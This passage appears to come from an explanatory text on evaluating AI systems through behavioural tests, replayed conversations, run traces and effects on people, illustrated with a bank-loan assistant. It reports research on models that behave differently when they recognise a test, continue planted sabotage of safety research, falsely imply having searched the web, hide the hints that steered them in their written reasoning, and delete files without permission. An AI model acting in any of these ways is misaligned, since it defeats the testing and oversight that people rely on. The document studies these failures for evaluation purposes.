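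These experiments measure how well people decide, and hardly address whether an applicant could use an explanation to challenge a decision. If the refusal letter had given her existing debts of 16,000 euros as the main reason, she could have told the bank that something was wrong, because she has no such debts. Any of the methods might have produced that reason, but she would have needed only the figure, which a data explanation of the kind the ICO describes could supply without any of them.

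## Evidence from controlled tests of behaviour

Feature attribution and counterfactuals explain one output by running a model on altered copies of one input. A behavioural test uses many inputs to find out when a system behaves in a particular way, such as drafting a refusal based on someone else's credit file.

Controlled tests of behaviour differ mainly in how people choose the inputs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and people compare models by their scores on it. A paired test uses pairs of inputs that differ in a single attribute. In adversarial testing, people or other models search for inputs that make a system fail. A simulated deployment imitates ordinary use as closely as possible, often by starting from records of real use.

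### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether conflicting addresses make the bank's assistant stop and query a credit file. She prepares two versions of each of 200 loan applications, one in which the address on the file matches the form and one in which it doesn't. She keeps everything else the same, including the system prompt, risk score, model version and temperature. The false addresses have to be as ordinary as the true ones. If they were all abroad, she couldn't tell whether the assistant was responding to the conflict or to the foreign country.

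The assistant queries both versions of 10 applications, neither version of 160, only the mismatched version of 24, and only the matching version of 6. Random variation can explain those 6, because two runs on identical text can differ. If the mismatch had no effect, each of the 30 applications with differing results would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur about once in 700 such tests. The mismatch therefore almost certainly has an effect, but a weak one, since the assistant queries only 34 of the 200 mismatched files and drafts letters from the other 166.

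The address is therefore a cause of the queries in Woodward's sense. The test shows when the behaviour occurs but not what mechanism produces it. The model may compare the two addresses, or it may react to any text that mentions two different towns. The investigator could distinguish these possibilities by testing another set of pairs, in which the addresses match but the applicant's employer is in a second town. Behavioural tests cannot distinguish procedures that always give the same output, such as the two ways of working out nested brackets.

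The counts also don't show what happens to the applicants behind the 166 letters. An officer might catch some of the errors, but only a trial that measures outcomes for people would show how many. Like the rule that Zhang and colleagues propose for tracing a pattern to its source, her result covers only the conditions tested. Adding one line to the system prompt, for example, might make the assistant query every mismatch.

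### Three hundred trials without a failure

Suppose the bank adds that line, and the assistant then queries all of 300 new mismatched files. The failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

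If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 percent. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 percent. But a system that fails 1 percent of the time will fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, and 300 trials can't distinguish these cases. The bound is about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million such trials.

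The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the investigator had run 30 files ten times each, and the outcome depended mostly on the file, she would effectively have 30 trials and a bound of about 10 percent. The calculation also assumes that she notices every failure. If she misses one in five, the bound for 300 trials rises from 1 percent to about 1.25 percent.

The most important assumption is that the trials resemble real use. If all her mismatches involve different towns, while most real mix-ups involve two flats in the same building, the 1 percent doesn't apply to those real mix-ups, and running more trials of the same kind would not help.

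Published benchmark results often lack even the simple part of this calculation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29, meaning that the best models score too close together for the benchmark to separate them well. A small lead may then come from chance, prompt wording, or contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training.

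### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently 18 models perform simple tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. Single-try accuracy is the share of these answers that were right. A stricter score estimates the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, sixteen right answers in total.

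If a model got a question right *c* times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C counts the ways of choosing four. With five right answers this is 5/15, or one third, although the single-try accuracy is 83 percent. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the family.

The five best models had a single-try accuracy of 96 to 98 percent, but averaged 85.8 percent on the stricter score, which required a model to be right every time. Differences between models were also larger on the stricter score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score.

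One average can describe very different systems. Suppose Anna's and Ben's assistants are each right 97 percent of the time. Anna's always gets the same 3 questions in 100 wrong and the rest right, while Ben's has a 3 percent chance of error on every question. If Anna's bad questions are spread at random, her assistant gets all sixteen answers right in about 89 percent of families (0.97⁴), compared with 61 percent for Ben's (0.97¹⁶). Anna can find the bad questions and send them to a person, but Ben can't, because a question his assistant got right yesterday may get a wrong answer today. Real models have both faults. Across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions a model got wrong all six times, and half to questions it got wrong only sometimes.

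An average score also doesn't show where the errors are. Visual perception errors made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's stricter score was 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks but 69.9 percent on vision, so its overall score would be a poor guide for a bank whose assistant reads only typed forms. Small changes in a question can also affect the results. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failures. A tester who had written only the other three questions would have concluded that nearly every model could do the task.

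The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so these percentages do not estimate how often models fail on simple questions in general. People answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly. Even a perfect score is uncertain, since a model that solves all 136 families has a lower bound of 97.3 percent.

A language model classified the wrong answers and found 132 slips in simple text procedures, most of them by the smallest models. In 42 of these, the tested model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Finding the cause of this mismatch would require evidence from inside the tested model.

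### A model and a chatbot built on it

*Humanity's First Exam* tested models without a system prompt or tools, so its results apply to models rather than deployed systems. Even so, some scores depended heavily on reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. When Kelly and colleagues reduced it from high to low for Gemini 4 Carbon, the stricter score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent, while the score on vision fell only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent. A provider that lowers this setting to save money could make the tested scores irrelevant without changing the model.

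Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a public dispute arose over whether a test had covered the deployed system. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search services, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Its founder, Gardner (2026), reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9 percent, the error could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. It is not known how many people missed a deadline because of a wrong answer.

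NPR, the American public broadcaster, presented the findings to the companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report, Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the testers did part of the work through an API, the interface developers use to connect their own software to a model. On the Claude website, the model also receives default instructions written by Anthropic. The testers answered that they had checked Claude's responses through both the API and the website and found them comparable.

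Anthropic's objection is right in principle, because a test through the API could miss changes to the website's default instructions, which the company had recently revised to improve responses to requests for voting advice. A Las Vegas Sun article about a similar test in 2024 also warned that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots. But the testers seem to have the stronger case, because they had used a paired test to look for the possible difference Anthropic named. The strength of that evidence depends on how many voting questions the paired test included and whether the errors matched as well as the overall rates.

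Even a flawless test of the website would not show which part of the system caused an error. A wrong registration deadline might come from the model's training data or from an old web page that the chatbot retrieved. The nonprofit's testers also asked the chatbots the same voting questions in English and Spanish, and got a refusal, an error or no answer 14 percent of the time in English and 32 percent in Spanish. The language evidently affected the results, but it could have done so through the model, the search or a filter.

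NPR also ran a small adversarial test, in which it posed as three different New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When NPR said that the user was in a hurry and pressed further, all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is true. The test showed that the refusals could fail, but an adversarial test cannot show how often they fail in ordinary use.

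How often they fail in practice also depends on how often people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of US conversations. That would be about 100 per million, although the estimate can rest on no more than a few dozen cases. If Claude gave a list in half of them, the rate would be 50 per million.

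### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness makes it harder to infer real behaviour from tests. Suppose a model never drafts a letter from a mismatched file when it classifies the case as a test, but does so in 2 percent of other cases. If it classifies 90 percent of test cases and 5 percent of real cases as tests, the tester will measure a failure rate of 0.2 percent, while the real rate is 1.9 percent. Running more trials would only make the 0.2 percent estimate more precise.

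Traditional tests are very easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI showed records of GPT-5.2's behaviour to a separate run of the same model and asked whether each came from a test. For each kind of traditional test, it classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the records as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. Typical clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

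Asking a model whether it is being evaluated measures what it can work out when prompted, but a model working on a task may not consider the question. In tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases, depending on the group of tests. In real use, it did so in 0.018 percent of cases. These figures may be too low, because readings of other models' activations suggest that a model can represent a test without mentioning it.

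A model's awareness that it is being tested may badly distort tests of some behaviours while hardly affecting tests of others. When Anthropic steered an early Mythos Preview against evaluation awareness, the model misbehaved more, mainly by cooperating more with misuse. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

External testers found no case in which an early version of Mythos Preview undermined AI safety research on its own initiative, but they advised caution about this result because the model could probably tell it was being tested. They also started some runs with small acts of sabotage already in the record. The model continued the sabotage in 12 percent of these runs, and a later version did so in 7 percent, compared with 3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers doubted that this situation would arise often in real use, because the model would first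 have to begin the sabotage itself.

### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can make a test resemble real use by building it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations between ChatGPT users and an existing model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. A new model then wrote the next response, and a grading model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same checks to its real conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

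The replayed conversations gave far fewer signs of being tests. On three measures of evaluation awareness, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. When the frequency of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time. A test made of prompts that had caused trouble before was right 54 percent of the time, little better than chance.

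For GPT-5.4, however, replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. This is partly because many rates hardly changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

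To find the source of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations. The model and the type of conversation then matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the surroundings, such as the tools or the software that generated the responses. Most of the largest errors remained, whereas with a perfect copy of the surroundings, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This controlled comparison shows that one model can misbehave at quite different rates in two environments meant to be alike.

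Agents are harder to replay because an unreleased model could delete real files during a test. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding runs from OpenAI's staff. They gave it aids such as the original run and a copy of the code from that time. A model trying to tell real runs from simulated ones mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 percent of the time without these aids and 49.5 percent with them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. However, using real tasks does not guarantee a realistic test. When the external testers of Mythos Preview reproduced deployment tasks with their own test software, the model identified the real runs with 78 percent accuracy.

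Invented tool responses also limit which failures a test can find. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes testing customer-service agents in simulated conversations, with invented responses replacing any tool that could change something. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration before customers encountered them, but could not show what the real tools would have done, how long they would have taken, or what side effects they would have had.

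The choice of conversations to replay can favour one model. Anthropic replayed coding sessions from the point just before a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. Mythos Preview acted destructively less often than Claude Opus 4.6, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions the researchers used. A new model that is dangerous only in situations where older models behaved well would look safe in such a test.

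Replays also often miss rare events. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10 percent chance of including one. Outside researchers rarely have access to recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, but that is still accurate enough for a rough audit.

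Before it adopts a new model, the bank could replay its past applications and count how often the new assistant drafts a letter from a mismatched file. But the old records contain only what the officer did with the old drafts, so the bank would still have to find out whether she would stop the new ones.

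## Evidence from the record of a run: information, tools and actions

The reason the bank's assistant drafted a refusal for one woman depends on what it received and did in her case. The main evidence for this is the trace, the stored record of the run. A behavioural test can measure how often the assistant makes a certain kind of mistake, but it can't explain this particular refusal.

### What shapes a run besides the model

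Much of what determines an agent's behaviour reaches the model as text in the system prompt, retrieved documents and tool results. Many agents also have a memory that stores notes from earlier work. Zhu and colleagues describe systems that keep such notes in a database and search it during long tasks, so a note saved in May can affect a letter written in June.

Permissions also affect a run, but they may not appear in the text. If the bank lets its assistant read stored credit files but not order new ones, that restriction may explain why the assistant never ordered one, even though it isn't in the prompt.

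A trajectory is the full sequence of events in a run. *From Features to Actions* defines it as

*τ* = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *s*_T)

where *s*ₜ is the agent's internal state at step *t* (its current plan and notes, for example), *a*ₜ is the action it takes, and *o*ₜ is the observation that comes back. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) adds a formula for how each action arises:

*a*ₜ = *π*_θ(· | *H*ₜ), with *H*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ)

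Here *π*_θ is the model with parameters *θ*, and *H*ₜ is the history available to it. In this second formula, *o*₀ is the initial input, such as the system prompt or the user's request, and each *o*ₜ comes just before *a*ₜ. Later observations include tool results, retrieved documents and memories.

The bank uses the same *θ* for every applicant that day. If the assistant refuses one applicant and approves another, the difference must come from *H* or from randomness in the choice of words.

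### An old credit file

In the original loan case, the assistant retrieved another customer's file. Suppose instead that the file is the applicant's own but out of date. She repaid a loan of 16,000 euros in April and has no other debts. In June, the retrieval software returns a copy of her file from March.

| Step | Action | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | System prompt with the 8 percent limit, and a form giving an income of 20,000 euros |
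| 1 | Request the applicant's credit file | A file dated 4 March, with debts of 16,000 euros |
| 2 | Call the scoring tool with debts of 16,000 and an income of 20,000 | A risk of 11 percent |
| 3 | Draft a letter of refusal | None |

The bank can find the cause by changing one thing at a time. If it keeps the model and supplies the current file, the scoring rule from earlier (5 + 0.5 × debts − 0.1 × income, in thousands of euros) gives 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 percent, well under the limit. If it keeps the old file and changes the model, any model that copies the figures correctly gets 11 percent again, and the bank's instructions require it to refuse. So the old file explains the refusal, while the model's weights explain only how it followed those instructions.

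The weights matter more for explaining why the assistant used the file instead of stopping to question its date, since another model might have stopped. The trace also doesn't explain why the retrieval software returned a copy from March. An engineer would have to look for the reason in the software's settings, which this trace doesn't include.

### How much the log has to keep

A log can show clearly that a run failed without showing where the failure began. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) measured this gap on 312 simulated runs in which an agent had to update one particular record. In 216 of the runs, the researchers planted a wrong or outdated reference at one of nine components, such as memory or retrieval. The reference had no effect until some steps later, when the software used it to look up a record and updated the wrong one without any error message. A final check then found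 the mismatch.

Given the full logs, five language models recognised almost every failure and found the step where the fault began in 33.8 to 97.2 percent of the faulty runs, depending on the model. Zhu and Pu then cut the logs down to general fields, such as the type and status of each step and the links between steps. The models still recognised failures almost perfectly, but found the origin at most 0.5 percent of the time. Nearly all their answers named the later step at which the wrong record changed. Two of the reduced logs kept only fields that map directly onto common logging standards, so a bank that follows a standard may still have a log of little use to an investigator.

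The most important field was the content of the decision, meaning which reference a component had selected. When Zhu and Pu removed only this field, no model found any origin. For the bank, this content would be the credit file's number and date, which an entry that reads only "credit file retrieved" leaves out.

Some pairs of runs had different origins but identical visible logs, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. The instructions explicitly allowed that answer. When the identical logs were fairly detailed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5 percent of cases. An engineer who asks a language model for the cause of a failure may therefore get a definite answer that the log can't support.

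These runs were synthetic, and real failures are harder to diagnose. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts mark the decisive step in each. An automated investigator with the full trace found that step in 30 percent of runs. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system's setup, its success rate fell to 17 percent. Letting it rerun parts of the system as well as read the full trace raised the rate only from 30 to 33 percent. The five newer models in Zhu and Pu's study did no better on nearly the same runs, finding the step in 10 to 24 percent of them, but they received shortened inputs.

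An earlier benchmark gave similar results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Some automated methods did worse than random guessing. The best one identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the decisive step in 14.2 percent, so although good logs are necessary, someone still has to interpret them.

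### Flags that go with failure

Traces are long, so researchers use language models to search them for known kinds of fault. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula and colleagues, February 2026) did this for 50 runs of a benchmark in which an agent handles airline customer service. GPT-5 received each trace without the run's outcome and flagged violations of six rules. One rule, state tracking consistency, requires the agent's account of the situation to stay coherent and up to date. An agent would break it by cancelling a booking and later treating it as active.

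GPT-5 flagged inconsistent state tracking in 52.6 percent of failed runs and 19.4 percent of successful ones. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5 percent of the time, while runs without it succeeded 73.5 percent of the time. The flag for incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs (45.2 percent) than in failed ones (31.6 percent), perhaps because the flag picks up small errors that agents recover from.

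The percentages imply that GPT-5 flagged 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but the paper's summary table lists 22 failures and 28 successes, so the exact figures are doubtful. Even if three runs counted as successes were failures, and GPT-5 flagged none of them, it would still have flagged a larger share of failures (45 percent) than of successes (21 percent).

The sample is also small. If the flag had nothing to do with success, a difference as large as 10 of 19 against 6 of 31 would arise about 3 percent of the time. Assuming the six flags are independent, the chance that at least one would look this good by luck is about 15 percent.

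Even a reliable difference would only be an association, as *From Features to Actions* acknowledges. A difficult request might cause both inconsistent tracking and failure. GPT-5 might also have been more likely to flag a run if its last messages showed that it had gone badly. To test for a cause, researchers could correct the agent's mistaken belief about a booking in the middle of a run and see whether the run then succeeds.

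On a second benchmark, made up of web research tasks, the agent succeeded in only 2 of 33 runs. GPT-5 flagged a poor choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures (48.4 percent) and in neither success. The paper treats such errors as decisive, but two successes are too few to support this. If the 15 flags were assigned to runs at random, both successes would avoid one 29 percent of the time.

### Comparing actions with evidence

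*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis and colleagues, September 2026) follows each part of a task through the run and compares what the agent acted on with the evidence it had, whereas flags point to kinds of fault. The method first splits the user's goal into requirements that someone could check separately. For the loan, these might be establishing the applicant's income, establishing her current debts, obtaining a risk score from both figures, and applying the limit.

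For each requirement at each step, a language model then proposes answers to three yes-or-no questions, with pointers to the passages in the trace that support them:

- Does the agent's next action treat the requirement as settled?
- Does the agent's own text, such as a written reflection, support it?
- Does anything that came back from outside, such as a tool result, support it?

Ordinary software discards answers with invalid pointers and assigns a label to each combination. If the agent acts as though a requirement is settled but neither source supports it, the label is "Ungrounded". Three other mismatch labels cover cases where evidence is available but the agent doesn't act on it.

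One requirement is to establish the applicant's current debts. The assistant's next action after receiving the file is to send a debt figure of 16,000 euros to the scoring tool, so it treats the requirement as settled. But the file is from March and doesn't establish what she owes in June, and the assistant has written nothing about the date. The label is therefore "Ungrounded", and the written explanation might read, "The assistant used a debt of 16,000 euros without evidence that the figure was current."

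This result depends on the word "current". If the model that splits up the goal had written only "establish the applicant's debts", the March file would satisfy the requirement and the label would be "Externally Grounded", which is not a mismatch. If the assistant had first written "her current debts are 16,000 euros", the method could also miss the problem by counting that sentence as internal evidence and labelling the requirement "Self Grounded", which is not a mismatch either.

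Vineis and colleagues tested the method on agents that answer questions using tools. A human annotator built the same kind of structured report by hand for 32 traces. The method's reports matched the annotator's on an average of 81.6 percent of requirements, with any discrepancy counted as an error. When a language model filled in the same form from a single prompt, its reports matched on an average of 6.1 percent. People also compared the method's final written explanations with ones a model wrote directly from the trace. They preferred the method's explanation for overall quality in 22 of 26 pairs and rated the other four equal.

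The automated evaluation covered 548 traces. The language model judge rated the method's explanation higher in 206 of 416 pairs, the other higher in one, and the two equal in the rest. It was much more lenient than people. On the traces that both had rated, it approved 83 percent of the directly written explanations, while the human raters approved 22 percent, and it flagged only 11 of the 33 explanations of all kinds that people had rated poor. The human results are therefore better evidence, although they come from only 12 questions. They show that the method's explanations match the trace and that people rate them highly. Neither evaluation tested whether a loan officer would stop more bad drafts with such an explanation.

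### Attributing an action to one part of the run

An investigator may not need a complete report if she only wants to know which item in the trace was most responsible for the refusal. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, built a benchmark for this question from 1,351 trajectories. The agent carried out its task as intended in 409 of them, did something unsafe in 532, and refused to do something unsafe in 410. Each trajectory is labeled with the item that was the primary cause of what the agent did. In one, an instruction in the agent's memory later led it to disclose banking records.

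The researchers tried two simple methods. Incremental attribution reveals the trajectory to a model item by item and measures how much each addition raises the probability of the final action. Leave-one-out attribution removes one item *c* from the complete trajectory *τ* and measures how much the probability falls:

score(*c*) = [log *p*(*y* | *τ*) − log *p*(*y* | *τ* without *c*)] / (number of tokens in *y*)

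where *y* is the text of the action. Leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 53.7 percent of trajectories, and the incremental method did so in 36.9 percent. Neither was better throughout. Leave-one-out did far better on refusals (69.7 percent against 15.4) and worse on actions that served the task (37.2 against 62.1).

Both methods did worse when the cause was further back. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found 85.2 percent of causes that came immediately before the action, but 36.8 percent of earlier ones. The loan case shows one way this can happen. Suppose the average log-probability of the refusal letter is −0.20 per token with the whole trajectory, −0.22 without the credit file, and −1.10 without the result of the scoring tool. The file scores 0.02 and the tool's result scores 0.90. The method removes the file from the text but doesn't run the scoring tool again, so the 11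 percent that came from the file stays in the text. An investigator who relied on these scores would repair the scoring tool, which worked correctly. Replaying the run from step 1 with the current file would show her that the problem began with the credit file.

Even average results for finding mistaken steps need to be compared with a baseline, because a method can score well by guessing where in a run the causes of failure usually occur. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confounding factor in this work, so it reports only the gain over a guess based on position.

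In 511 of the 1,349 trajectories that Chen, Sun and colleagues evaluated, the labelled cause came immediately before the action. Someone who always named the item just before the action, without reading anything, would therefore be right 37.9 percent of the time. This is slightly better than the incremental method and about 16 percentage points worse than leave-one-out.

The labels are uncertain too. Language models helped to produce them, and Chen, Sun and colleagues accept that some trajectories have other plausible explanations. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* also cites researchers who consider labelling a single cause ill-posed in many cases. For the refusal, one person might reasonably name the old file as the cause, and another the missing check on its date.

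### Is the written reasoning faithful?

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act or answer, and a trace may include this text. The reasoning is itself model output and may omit or misstate what influenced the model, even though it looks like a direct explanation of what the model did.

The usual test of an assistant's written reasoning is to add a hint to its input. The bank could take applications that its assistant would approve and add the line "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one." If the assistant then refuses one and its reasoning mentions only the applicant's income, the reasoning has left out something that changed the result.

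In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran such a test with multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases and that of DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with public weights and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The rates varied little with the number of parameters and more with the kind of hint. Models mentioned a hint about their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5 percent of cases, and a hint from unauthorised access to the answer key in 79.4 percent.

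These percentages depend heavily on the method, so a single rate for "the faithfulness of reasoning models" would mean little. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps because his hints were more explicit, the model had changed, or his criteria were broader. When he used two classifiers to decide whether the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning acknowledged the hint, one gave an overall rate of 69.7 percent and the other 82.6 percent.

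Which text the bank stores also matters. Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint, in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of these cases. In 11.8 percent, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint. Storing the reasoning is clearly worthwhile, but the manager's note may have had an effect even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

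Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower rate. The 11 models tested in December 2025 mentioned a hint in 20.7 percent of trials. But this figure includes trials in which the hint didn't change the answer, and a model that ignored a hint had no influence to report. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, the models answered yes 99.4 percent of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them, but this doesn't follow, because a model can search the earlier text and find the hint when asked.

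Telling models to report any hints raised the reporting rate to 100 percent. It also made them report hints in 68.2 percent of control trials that contained none, and it reduced their accuracy. A bank that tells its assistant to list every influence on a decision may therefore get a list that includes all the real influences and some invented ones.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A few sentences can't include everything that affected a large computation, but what they include may still be true. They took reasoning that didn't mention a decisive hint and replaced it with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases, so the reasoning had contributed to it. They also had models answer repeatedly. When one small model received a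 hint from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the hint was close to 90 percent. More attempts hardly raised that chance for hints given as metadata or visual marks.

The objection is right about what "unfaithful" should mean, and it is a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning altogether, but it is less helpful to an investigator. The only reasoning in the bank's trace is the text that preceded the letter. If that text omits the manager's note, she won't learn about the note from it, and it makes little difference to her that another attempt might have mentioned it.

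A stricter test changes the reasoning itself. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step with a contradictory one and lets the agent continue. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it is consistent with the answer and if altering it changes the later reasoning or the answer. The bank could change "the risk is 11 percent" to "the risk is 3 percent" and see whether the assistant still refuses. If it approves, the sentence affected the decision. A refusal could mean that the sentence had no effect, or that the model read the 11 percent again in the tool's result, which is still in the prompt. The investigator would have to change both the sentence and the tool's result to find out.

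### What a complete trace leaves open

Suppose the bank logs everything, including the cache settings and the assistant's reasoning. The trace shows that the date "4 March" and the figure of 16,000 euros were both in the prompt, and that the assistant used the figure but did not act on the date. It doesn't show why the date had so little effect. Replaying the run with other dates could establish how old a file has to be before the assistant questions it. Explaining how the model weighs the date against the figure would need evidence from its activations, which can also contain information that the written reasoning omits.

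The trace also can't show whether it was acceptable to use the file. It shows that the file was about three months old, but whether that is too old depends on the bank's rules, the law, and what an applicant can fairly expect. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* explicitly leaves aside whether the agent's final answer is correct. The flags in *From Features to Actions* do reflect a judgement, made by the people who wrote the six rules.

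Even finding the decisive step can require a view about who should have done what. Chen, Wang and colleagues define it as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component has the job of catching an error and misses it, they place the failure at the missed check. The officer signed the letter after the assistant's run had ended. If her job includes checking the dates of credit files, the decisive step under this definition is her signature, which isn't in the assistant's trace. Otherwise, it is an earlier step in the assistant's run. Only the bank's written procedures or the officer herself could show whether checking the dates was her job, because the events are the same either way.

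## Evidence from effects on people

The trace of the loan run ends with a draft letter, but the refusal affects the applicant only after that. She might borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, lose work when her old van breaks down, or get the loan after all because the officer notices the mistake. A downstream effect of the assistant is the difference between what happened with the assistant in use and what would have happened without it:

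effect = *Y*(with the system) − *Y*(without the system)

*Y* can be any outcome, such as her income over the following year. Each person experiences only one of the two situations, so nobody can observe both terms for her. Researchers therefore compare groups to estimate average effects.

Suppose the bank's clerks used the same retrieval software before the assistant arrived, and never compared addresses. They would have refused the applicant too, so the assistant's draft was wrong but made no difference to the decision. But if the clerks used to phone applicants about large debts, she lost the loan because of the assistant. The trace would be the same in both cases. The assistant's effect also depends on whether "without the assistant" means with clerks, with an older program, or with no lending at that branch.

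### Why accuracy does not determine the effect

Suppose one assistant wrongly refuses 30 of every 1,000 applicants, but officers catch 20 of the mistakes because they are crude. Another wrongly refuses 20 of every 1,000, but its letters are so plausible that officers catch only 4. The second assistant is more accurate, yet the bank sends out 16 wrong letters with it, compared with 10 with the first.

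Staff in real workplaces both ignore good advice and accept bad advice. In 16 Kenyan clinics, a language model checks the notes of clinical officers, who treat patients but are not physicians. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician review of 1,469 records from 2024. The model's treatment guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99 percent of the records, but that figure would not have predicted the other findings. The officers left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of the records. The reviewers judged some of the advice actively harmful in 115 cases, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record. In 118 cases, the final notes fully removed a risk present in the officer's first version.

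People also work around a system. A loan officer who thinks the 8 percent limit is too strict might leave a small debt off the form. Applicants might pay off a credit card the week before they apply and run it up again afterwards, so that a score which used to predict repayment no longer does. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) consider it a warning sign if earlier attempts to correct a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response. They argue that in such cases another algorithm would only cover up a system that needs fundamental change.

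The procedure for acting on an AI system's output can matter more than the output itself. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police came and handcuffed the student. The error would have done little harm if someone had looked at the picture before the police responded.

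### Five designs

| Design | What it compares | What it can attribute to the system | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Groups that chance assigns to have the system or not | The average effect of the system as people used it in the trial | People unlike those in the trial, and anyone affected after it ends |
| Before-and-after comparison | Outcomes before and after the system's introduction | The change, if nothing else relevant changed at the same time | People who stopped coming |
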